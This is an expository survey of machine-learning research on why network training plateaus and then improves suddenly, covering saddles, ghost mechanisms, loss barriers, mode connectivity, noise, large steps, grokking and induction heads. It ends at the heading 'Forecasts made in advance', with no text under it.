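Zhang and colleagues' conclusions about saddles and invariant paths apply to deep networks, but their analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only networks with two layers of weights. The analysis also assumes a very small learning rate, and parts of it are heuristic. They show simulations of deeper networks that learn in stages and conjecture which kind of stage to expect, but they give no general proof. They also don't know in which layers of a transformer new units would come into use, or whether whole layers might come into use instead.

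Full proofs exist mostly for simpler models. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends one of these proofs to deep diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of multiplied weights, like many copies of the toy network side by side. The proof applies in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. In practice, networks start with larger weights, and the sharp steps in the mathematics become rounded, as they did for the two patterns that started at 0.001.

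Zhang and colleagues think networks that use the tanh function probably don't learn from saddle to saddle in general. Tanh, an S-shaped curve that many older networks apply to each neuron's output, is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights begins like a linear one, with all its neurons lining up. But once the weights grow, the lined-up neurons no longer behave like a single neuron, so nothing keeps the network on the path to the next saddle.

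Training can plateau near saddle points. Maleknia and Sato trained a network of two tanh neurons on 100 data points for two million steps. The network first slowed down near weights at which a smaller network could compute the same function, then moved to a region close to the best solution. When random errors were added to the data, the network slowly left that region too and ended up overfitting.

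The theory is a plausible explanation for the models people use, but it still needs testing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the link between sudden changes and saddle-to-saddle learning is not fully established in realistic transformers. They add that a sharp change in overall behaviour can come from components that each change gradually.

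### Ghosts in recurrent networks

A plateau can also occur without a saddle. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, found another cause in recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next and can use it as short-term memory. They studied tasks in which the network must wait a set time before responding.

Dinc and colleagues' simplest model has one state, x, and one trainable number, r. Within each trial, x starts at 0 and changes at the rate r + x². If r is negative, x settles at a resting point and the model never responds. If r is positive, there is no resting point, and after a delay of π/(2√r) x shoots upwards, which counts as the response. When r is positive but tiny, x moves slowly past the place where a resting point would be if r were slightly lower. They call this slow spot a ghost.

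If the model should respond after 100 units of time, the right value of r is about 0.000247. The loss is how long the output is wrong, which is the difference between the delay and 100 for delays under 200. Dinc and colleagues started r at ten times the right value, which gives a delay of about 32 and a loss of about 68. There, changing r has little effect on the delay, so the slope of the loss is shallow. As r falls towards the right value, the slope becomes about 32 times as steep.

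With a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the loss fell abruptly at around step 1,500. According to the paper's formula, the first half of the improvement takes about 1,500 steps and the second half about 35. After the drop, r oscillated close to its correct value but stayed positive throughout, so no resting point appeared or disappeared during training. Training adjusted a single number without switching the network from one kind of internal behaviour to another, and the loss was far more sensitive to that number near the solution.

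The same steep slope makes the solution easy to overshoot. If r drops below a quarter of its right value, the delay exceeds 200 and the model doesn't respond within the trial. The loss is then flat, so training stops for good. In this example, learning fails once the learning rate reaches about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the loss is averaged over time, the largest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay reduces it by a factor of 16. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) also derives this scaling.

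Dinc and colleagues then looked for ghosts in networks of 100 neurons. When they restricted the connections so that a single number could describe the network's state, training behaved as it had in the simple model. The loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed, and a higher learning rate pushed the network into a region with almost no slope, where it remained stuck.

A less restricted network had to remember one of two cues and report it after a delay. Its loss dropped sharply twice, for different reasons. At the first drop, new resting points appeared, one for each answer, so the network's internal behaviour did change in kind. It could now tell the cues apart but answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed and delayed the answers. Both drops looked like sudden improvements on the loss curve, and the difference between them was visible only in the network's internal states.

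Networks with unrestricted connections also formed ghosts, alongside ordinary resting points and other slow regions. But on the simple waiting task, giving the network more trainable dimensions shortened learning and made the loss fall less sharply. Larger recurrent networks may therefore learn to wait less abruptly than the one-number model predicts.

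## Can gradient descent cross a barrier, by noise or by a large step?

The barrier version of the argument relies on barriers that the weights can't cross through either batch noise or a large step. Researchers long assumed such barriers existed, and in 2014 three of them used a simple method to look for one.

### The line from start to solution

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) trained seven models, including image classifiers and a recurrent language model. For each one, they measured the loss along a straight line through weight space from the starting weights to the final ones. In most of the models, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line.

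Two models had bumps on the line. A convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near its starting weights, perhaps because those weights were too large. A generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but training followed a path well away from it.

Training doesn't follow the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, so a smooth loss along that line shows only that an easy route existed. Goodfellow and colleagues also examined the loss around the paths training actually took and found no sign that local minima or saddle points slowed it. They suspected that training was slow for more ordinary reasons, such as noisy gradient estimates and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others.

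All seven models did well on competitive benchmarks, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues admit that researchers may have got those results by searching for settings that happen to be easy to train. The line also stops at the solution training found, so this test would not detect a much better solution behind a barrier.

### Why two-dimensional pictures mislead

A point with zero slope is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. Suppose each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then a quarter of zero-slope points would be minima with two weights, but only about one in 10³⁰ would be with 100 weights.

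Real directions are not independent coin flips, but *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reviews more careful calculations for random functions that support the same conclusion. In those functions, almost all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible, and zero-slope points with a high loss are nearly always saddles. Pascanu, Dauphin and colleagues (2014) add in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* that the plateau around a saddle can easily be mistaken for a local minimum. A network's loss is not a random function, so these results make bad minima less likely but do not rule them out.

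Extra weights can also add a path around a barrier. The toy network, with output vw and right answer 1, has one solution at v = w = 1 and another at v = w = −1. Every path between them crosses a barrier, because v has to pass through zero, where the loss is 0.5.

With a second pair of weights, whose product is added to the first pair's, a path of zero loss connects the two solutions. If both weights in the first pair are cos φ and both in the second are sin φ, the output is cos²φ + sin²φ, which is always 1, so the loss stays at zero. As φ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the weights in the first pair move from 1 to −1, while the second pair's product rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. The loss still rises to 0.5 in the middle of the straight line between the same two solutions.

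### Paths between trained networks

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) says researchers expected training a network from different random starts to produce isolated solutions separated by high barriers. In 2018, two groups found simple curved paths between such solutions along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along a path make different predictions on new data, so they are not just rearranged copies of one function. According to *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019), a path can consist of just two straight segments joined at a bend.

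Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, found such paths between small transformers that had learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. Along them, the loss never rose above 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. They got similar results in ten repetitions and conjecture that all the solutions form one connected region. This suggests an account of grokking without a barrier, in which the network fits its training examples and then keeps moving through weights with low training loss until it reaches weights that also give low loss on unseen examples.

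*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint of the straight line between two trained models often has a very high loss, even where a curved path avoids it. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured the loss along this line for pairs of separately trained Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. The highest loss on the line exceeded the average loss of the two ends by 4.6 to 9.9. For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8.

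Li and Shen then rewrote the models in ways that leave their functions unchanged, such as reordering attention heads and rotating the coordinates of the internal lists of numbers. When they searched for rewritings that lower the loss along the line, the barriers shrank to between 0.18 and 0.86. Much of the barrier between the Pythia models therefore came from storing similar solutions in different arrangements. OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, kept a much higher barrier than a Pythia model of similar size. Gradient descent does not perform such rewritings, however, so the result is better evidence of how alike the solutions are than of whether training could move between them.

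Some barriers are real. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity* gives an example of a two-layer network that has more than enough weights, but whose best solutions are not all joined by low-loss paths. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that in narrow networks the zero-loss solutions can split into separate groups, and that different variants of gradient descent can end up in different groups. The one-pair toy network has such a split. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a proof that the solutions of certain one-layer networks all become connected as the networks grow, but no general theorem covers deep networks.

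These paths weaken the barrier version considerably. But the methods that found them required both endpoints in advance, whereas gradient descent uses only the local slope. On the floor of a level valley that slope is close to zero, so a network there may have no signal to follow even though no barrier blocks it. Both endpoints were also solutions that training had already reached, and these methods cannot search for a path to a solution that nobody has found.

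### A plateau at a saddle

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) studied what holds a network on one kind of plateau. The task is a lookup in which each six-character string has K possible answers and a two-character selector picks the right one. A network that uses the selector can bring the loss to zero, but one that ignores it can do no better than give all K answers equal probability, for a loss of log K (the natural logarithm), which is 3.0 when K is 20.

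The loss of a transformer with about 600,000 weights reached log K within a few hundred steps, stalled there, and then dropped sharply to almost zero. For K between 3 and 36, the plateau's height was on average within about 1% of log K. Its length depended on the number of training examples. It lasted about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples, whatever the value of K, and about 3,950 steps with 20,000.

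The network learned all the strings at roughly the same time. Halfway through the wait, it had not reached 80% accuracy on any of 200 sampled strings. With K at 10, the share of strings above that accuracy rose from under 5% at about step 1,400 to over 80% at about step 2,400. This rise was quick compared with the whole run, but it took about a thousand updates.

Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss around the weights during the plateau. With K at 20, the largest upward curvature was about 2.8, but one direction curved downward, at about −0.005. The network was therefore at a saddle, and the direction it could escape along curved some 560 times less than the steepest upward direction. The lowest curvature turned positive only after the drop.

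The movement of the weights fits this picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Between successive weight changes it was about 0.04 on the plateau, so the weights mostly wandered there, and about 0.8 at the drop. Wandering covers little distance, since a hundred unrelated moves typically carry the weights only about as far as ten moves of the same length in a single direction.

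To see when the network began to use the selector, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and checked whether the loss went up. Early on the plateau, shuffling made no difference. On average, it began to raise the loss about halfway through the total wait before the drop. Midway through the drop, switching off one attention head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.72, more than switching off any other head.

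The case against a barrier also rests on noise. If noise had to knock the network over a barrier, more noise should shorten the wait. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 instead lengthened it from 2,100 steps to 7,550, a 3.6-fold delay. Smaller batches, which are noisier, had a less clear effect:

| Batch size | Steps until the drop | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
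| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

A smaller batch uses fewer examples per step, so counting steps exaggerates the difference. By number of examples, the batch size of 32 was clearly slower, but 512, which has the least noise, was also slower than 128 and 256.

Sahasrabudhe tested seven explanations of the plateau and rejected six, including barrier crossing. The network did not learn the strings one by one. The plateau did not get longer with K, or with the number of strings, once the total number of examples was fixed. A two-layer linear network stayed on the plateau for all 30,000 steps, so a linear mechanism was not enough. Wrong labels on a fifth of the examples, which might have helped the network leave the plateau, made it last 16 times longer, though they also made the task harder. The test of the seventh explanation,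 that the curvature grows more lopsided as K rises, was inconclusive.

Most of these results come from one seed and one small model. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds per setting, the waits varied a lot and did not always rise with the learning rate. With 20,000 examples, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.003 increased the average wait from 5,750 steps to 30,300. But with 10,000 examples, the average wait rose from 5,950 steps to 9,867 and then fell to 8,533 as the learning rate went from 0.003 to 0.005 to 0.007. The curvature is better evidence than the noise, because a point where the loss curves downward in some direction cannot be a local minimum, whatever effect noise has.

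### A barrier that noise can cross

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which networks sit in a metastable state and leave it only when batch noise pushes them over a barrier. A metastable state is stable against small disturbances but is not the best state available.

The barrier comes from L2 regularisation, a common penalty on the squared weights that is added to the loss. Take a chain of three multiplied weights, all starting at zero, with a target output of 0.8. Raising each weight to 0.1 brings the output to 0.001 and lowers the error term by about 0.0008. A penalty of 0.16 times the sum of the squared weights adds 0.0048, so the total loss rises. The output has to grow much larger before the reduction in error exceeds the penalty. A chain of two weights has no such barrier,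 and neither does a linear network without the penalty.

From a standard model in physics, Ersoy and Wiesner derive a waiting time of

τ = τ₀ e^(cB/η)

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, c a number that grows with the barrier's height, and τ₀ a constant. If the exponent is 10, doubling the learning rate halves it to 5 and makes the wait about 150 times shorter.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, which had to learn two patterns. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They then trapped it by training it under a stronger penalty until it kept only one pattern, and then weakening the penalty. It stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second pattern. In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, a trapped network's test error fell late and sharply, which resembles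 grokking.

The waits fitted the formula well. Across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, a straight line through log τ against B/η accounted for 99.1% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because smaller steps slow down every kind of movement. If the wait were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same straight-line fit would still account for about 91%. The barrier they infer from the fit is also far higher than the one they calculate along the easiest way out, a gap they attribute to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

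Ersoy and Wiesner show that noise can carry a network over a barrier, after which the network improves suddenly. The title's claim to explain grokking goes further than the evidence, because their network was never trapped when it started from random weights, as ordinary training does.

### Does noise help or hurt?

More noise shortens the wait in Ersoy and Wiesner's account and lengthens it in Sahasrabudhe's. Both can be right, because the networks were stuck for different reasons. A network behind a barrier needs a push uphill, which noise can provide, while a network on Sahasrabudhe's saddle needs to keep moving along one very shallow downhill direction, and noise in the steeper directions can disrupt that movement. Noise can still be necessary at other saddles. If the toy network starts exactly at zero, it never moves without noise.

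The two studies also share a weakness, because raising the learning rate makes the steps both noisier and longer. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, tried to separate these effects in a small recurrent network that had to remember pairs of symbols among distractors. Each run either jumped above 90% accuracy after a long plateau at about 3% or never left the plateau.

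Aquino-Michaels varied batch size and learning rate together and estimated how they change the chance of escape at any given moment. The study measured noise as the learning rate squared divided by the batch size. With noise held constant, the chance of escape rose with roughly the third power of the learning rate, and it fell with roughly the 1.65th power of the noise. Doubling the learning rate at a fixed batch size therefore multiplies the chance by 8 through longer steps and by about 0.1 through extra noise, or about 0.8 overall. Doubling the batch size alone roughly triples the chance of escape.

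So changing the learning rate alone cannot show what noise does, and Ersoy and Wiesner changed nothing else, keeping the batch size at 64. Their formula predicts that the wait to escape grows exponentially with batch size. Trying several batch sizes on the trapped network at a fixed learning rate would be a much better test of whether noise frees it.

### When steps are too large for the valley

The proof that plain gradient descent cannot jump a barrier assumes a small learning rate. With a larger one it can, even in the toy network. Suppose the weights start at v = w = 2, where tiny steps would lead down to v = w = 1. The slope for each weight is 6, so a single step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes both weights by −3, to v = w = −1, the other solution on the far side of the barrier. However, the jump started from a loss of 4.5, well above the barrier's 0.5, and not from the bottom of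 a basin.

If the bottom of a valley is a bowl with curvature c, one step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If ηc is more than 2, each step lands on the opposite side, further from the bottom than the one before.

The toy network has a solution at v = 4 and w = 0.25, where the curvature is about 16. With a learning rate of 0.15, the largest stable curvature is 2/0.15, or about 13.3. If w starts slightly off, at 0.26, the loss is only 0.0008, but each step overshoots by more than the last, and the loss reaches about 2.5 by step 13. Meanwhile v shrinks, which lowers the curvature until the swings die down and the weights settle near v = 3.1 and w = 0.32, where the curvature is about 10. Researchers call this a catapult, meaning a sharp rise in loss after which the weights settle at a flatter solution.

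In this example, the network outputs 1 at both solutions, so the catapult made no difference to a user. A zero-loss path joins the two solutions, so the catapult did not reach a new basin either. A spike in the loss followed by a recovery is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a different way to solve its task.

In larger networks, curvature tends to rise during training until it nears the stable limit, then stay there while the weights bounce from side to side, a state known as the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, traced the bouncing to small groups of unusual training examples that pull in opposite directions. For example, an image classifier quickly learned that blue sky suggests a plane, which helped it classify planes but hurt it on other objects photographed against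 the sky. As curvature rose, the loss on one group went up while the loss on the other went down, then the reverse, with larger swings each time until the overall loss spiked.

The swings also affected which cues the network relied on. With a normal learning rate, its response to a plain sky-coloured image grew at first, then slowly faded as it turned to other cues. In a similar network trained with a very small learning rate, responses of this kind kept growing. Large steps may therefore move a network away from a shortcut that small steps would strengthen, as the cow classifier would need to move away from relying on grass. However, the change after the spikes was slow, and Rosenfeld and Risteski describe their explanation as incomplete.

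### What one very large step can learn

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) extends work that Ba and colleagues began in 2022 on how much a network can learn in a single gradient descent step. The network has two layers, and its width, number of inputs and number of training examples all grow together. If the first layer stays random and only the second is trained, the network learns just the linear part of its target, the part that a weighted sum of the inputs could capture.

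Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the first layer before fitting the second. The step added a single strong direction to the random weights, aligned with the linear part of the target. If the target depends on only one direction in the inputs, the network then predicts better than it could with random first-layer weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) calls the improvement potentially dramatic, depending on the learning rate.

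Later work let the step size grow with the width N, as N^α with α below ½. For a width of 10,000 and α = 0.4, the step size is about 40 times a constant. At certain values of α, the error changes abruptly as the network starts to learn nonlinear parts of the target. But the network still learns only one direction in one step, and it learns nothing useful if the target has no linear part.

Moniri and Hassani worked out that if the sizes of two steps grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, the second step adds α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down. That is one direction when both exponents are 0.3, and four when both are 0.4. If the second step reuses the first step's training examples, it can also find directions in targets with no linear part, which it cannot do with fresh examples.

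Useful features can therefore appear in one or two updates instead of thousands. But the single step only found a direction already present in the slope at the starting weights. Small steps might have made the same progress gradually, so the step was not a jump to a solution unrelated to that slope.

Large steps can also work on simpler problems. Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* reports Ben Grimmer's proof that gradient descent can run almost three times faster if it occasionally takes a huge step. In one sequence of 127 steps, the middle step had a length of 370, where the conventional limit is 2. The proof covers only convex losses, which have no barriers to cross.

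*Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that very large steps, adjusted during training, can make the loss arbitrarily small right after a short initial phase, both in logistic regression and in a simple two-layer network. This may be partly because, once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss. A very large step could then greatly reduce the loss without changing any of the classifier's answers.

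### Language models and the catapulting proposal

There is less evidence about language models. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* states that a model like GPT-3 can memorise whole pages of text after training on them once, but it gives no measurements. If so, a few updates can add a lot of information to a model. However, memorising a page is very different from finding a new method for solving a problem.

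The essay's larger proposal is untested. It would use repeated bursts of high learning rate to drive a very large network towards better algorithms, on the assumption that straight low-loss lines "seemingly" join all such networks. Li and Shen's measurements show large barriers on those lines until someone rearranges the weights, so the proposal would need curved low-loss paths that training can find.

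Gwern suggests ways to test the idea on a small scale. One is to train small language models on arithmetic, score them only on the hardest thousandth of problems, and see whether catapulting makes those errors fall faster as training grows. Researchers could then look inside the network for a genuine arithmetic procedure. Another is to check whether a small image classifier trained with catapulting resists adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

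Gwern also proposes repeatedly training a model on one problem it cannot solve, in the hope that its weights eventually move to a new basin and it produces a different kind of answer. The essay compares this to a person who thinks about a problem for a long time, seems to get nowhere, and then has an insight.

Gwern expects a catapulted model to do worse than an ordinary one on most tests until late in training, so for much of the run nobody could tell from poor scores whether the experiment had failed or just needed more training.

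## Does anything change inside the network before the jump?

A flat score does not show whether a network is stuck or about to improve, so researchers have looked inside networks for changes that come before a jump. They use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that moves before the score does. Much of this work began with grokking, or delayed generalization.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of jump in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what it meant only from the equations it appeared in.

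The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and got almost all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little improvement before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The climb could therefore have taken hundreds of thousands of steps. It looks sudden mainly on a graph where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width.

The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. The network never generalized on one table, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, in the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

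### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-block transformer that added numbers modulo 113. Every training step used the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so batch noise could not have caused the jump. The network memorized the training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 steps.

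The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Standard trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 while the one that is 8 too high totals about 1.4.

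Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They then turned the two kinds of edit into progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five are removed. It rises as the network switches from relying on memory to relying on the trigonometry.

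| Steps | What the loss curves show | What the progress measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, loss on unseen pairs stays high | The network memorises and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the general algorithm is forming |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss on unseen pairs drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply, as the network loses what it memorised |

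So the visible jump came after the network had built the general algorithm. Until the jump, the memorised material still contributed to the network's answers on unseen pairs and made them wrong.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. That fraction was 0.1% in their experiments, so a weight would fall to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps if gradient updates did not maintain it. Weight decay favours the trigonometric algorithm because it needs less total weight than memorising does. Their networks did not grok this task without weight decay or a similar penalty.

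With enough training data, the delay disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply during training. Leftover memorized answers can therefore explain why generalization comes late, but they can't explain every sharp fall in loss.

### What sets the length of the wait

Later work treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution, and then confirmed that it happens.

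Other researchers have studied the overall size of the weights, or weight norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that a network can fit its training examples with large weights but needs moderate ones to generalize. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by fixing the norm. When they let small networks train freely on modular addition, the norm at grokking barely varied, and with a modulus of 59 it was always close to 55. Grokking did not require that particular norm, though, since the networks still grokked when the norm was held at other values throughout training. The wait grew exponentially with the norm, and holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled it. If a run had stopped too early, the network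 would have seemed unable to generalize. Rescaling the weights once without then fixing the norm made little difference, because training soon brought the norm back.

The same group's *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so doubling weight decay roughly halves the delay.

Weight norm is only part of the explanation, though. Truong and colleagues found that its effect changed in networks that rescale their internal numbers, as most language models do. They also cite cases of grokking with growing weights and no weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay either. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler model that can learn the useful feature almost fully while leftovers from fitting the training data keep its accuracy down. This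 resembles what Nanda and colleagues saw before the clean-up, and it can happen without weight decay.

### Plateaus without memorising

Plateaus also occur when every training step uses fresh examples, as with Gopalani and Hu's network for summing neighbouring numbers. During its plateau, that network already had a partial solution that got the first output right, which only required copying the first number, but got most of the sums wrong. A similar network trained to add numbers of up to four digits could predict early on whether the answer had a leading 1, but not the other digits.

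While the network was repeating outputs on the plateau, the lists of numbers that represented different output positions inside it pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. A network that represents two positions in almost the same way tends to give the same output for both.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the first step, the network learned faster and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last much longer.

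Gopalani and Hu also froze the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each input) and attention weights from a trained network, then trained everything else from a random start. The network learned much faster, with no significant plateau. A long plateau remained when they instead supplied the trained embeddings and output layer without the attention weights, or the trained small network that updates each position. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck, but they do not know why it is so slow.

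They found the early similarity in language models too. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, it rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. So language models also pass through a stage of repetitive output, but this does not show that any particular skill arrives suddenly when that stage ends.

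### A network that copies until step 15,000

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, studied a task in which the plateau has an even simpler explanation. The network saw a seven-by-seven grid of numbers with about 30% of them hidden, and had to fill in the hidden ones. Every row was a mixture of the same two underlying rows, so the visible numbers were usually enough to work out the rest. Each training step used 256 new grids.

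The loss stayed nearly flat until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network copied the visible numbers and predicted zero for the hidden ones. Given how the grids were generated, always guessing zero for the hidden numbers gives an average squared error of about 0.222, and the network's error at step 4,000 was 0.224. When Gopalani and colleagues replaced the symbol for a hidden entry with a number, the network output that number.

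After the drop, many attention heads focused on the row or column of the number the network was processing. When Gopalani and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all positions, the error on the hidden numbers rose from 0.013 to 0.218, almost back to its plateau level, while the visible numbers remained fairly accurate.

They also moved the finished attention weights into the network as it was at step 4,000, but the error on the hidden numbers stayed at 0.225. Correct attention doesn't help until the rest of the network can use it. In this test they measured the patched network immediately, whereas in the later experiment, where supplying the attention removed the plateau, the remaining parts had time to learn.

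Gopalani and colleagues also tracked individual components while holding the others at their final values. The components reached their best settings at quite different times, although the loss curve showed a single drop.

### Parts that depend on one another

An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came next. If "Ada Okafor" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the score for "Okafor" as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how these heads form in language models during a short window of training, when the models also get sharply better at using earlier text. That window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay.

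Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the jump in a transformer with two layers of attention. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. During the plateau, it chose between the two labels with 50% accuracy. Then its loss suddenly fell close to zero.

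The finished solution has three parts. A head in the first layer copies information about each character to the position of its label. A head in the second layer matches the new character with that information, then copies the matching label to the output. If any part is missing, the other two achieve very little.

To study the parts separately, Singh and colleagues supplied some of them in finished form from the first step and let the network learn the rest. When they supplied the whole first-layer part, the sudden change still occurred and was sharper, taking about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of labels, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. The loss curve was also much smoother when the network had only the matching left to learn.

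The jump is sharp because performance depends on several parts multiplied together. Suppose three parts each improve steadily from 0 to 1, and performance is their product. Halfway through, performance is only 0.125, and the other 0.875 comes in the second half. Training makes the jump even sharper, as it did for the chain of three multiplied weights, because each part's training signal depends on how well the other two already work.

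The parts may not be learned smoothly in an ordinary run, however. Singh and colleagues showed that each part is learned smoothly when the others are already in place. When they are not, the parts slow one another's learning, so each may improve slowly and then quickly, as both weights in the toy network do.

Multiplication within each head explains the jump better than addition across heads does. In explaining the same experiment, Barez and colleagues say that many heads gradually become induction heads, that their contributions mostly add up, and that the sharp change comes from their combined effect. But gradual changes normally add up to a gradual total. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, and these still had a sudden drop, though at a different time.

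The three parts also help explain when the jump comes. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying of labels, while using more labels slowed the copying instead. Either change delayed the drop in loss.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Like Gopalani and Hu's attention curve, restricted loss can be computed only if researchers know the finished solution, in this case the five frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures this way, by analysing the finished mechanism and then going back through saved checkpoints. A network also has so many internal quantities that some will rise before a jump by coincidence.

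Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures of grokking describe properties of the trained weights without proving that those properties are necessary. For modular arithmetic, they propose a simpler measure that doesn't require knowing the frequencies: the average distance between the network's internal representations of neighbouring numbers. They report that it tracks the loss on unseen examples almost exactly, so it is a convenient substitute for that loss but gives little early warning of the jump.

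The best reply is to change the measured quantity and see whether the jump changes too. Gopalani and Hu did this with attention, and the plateau became shorter or longer as expected. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers built the function of the first-layer head directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier.

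Interventions can also provide evidence that a measure doesn't explain the jump. Researchers often track induction heads by how strongly the first-layer head attends to the previous item. Singh and colleagues gave the network a perfect version of that attention pattern from the start, and the loss still plateaued and then dropped in a similar way.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that during grokking the weights move mostly along one direction, and that the curvature of the loss in other directions rises steeply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalizes. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the main direction prevented grokking, but artificially increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. The rise in curvature may therefore be an early sign of grokking but not its cause.

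These experiments show which internal changes matter, but not that anyone could have identified them in advance. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that no earlier measure of grokking had met all three of these criteria: intervening on it affects the jump, it predicts the jump beforehand, and its threshold is stable across tasks and seeds.

### Forecasts made in advance

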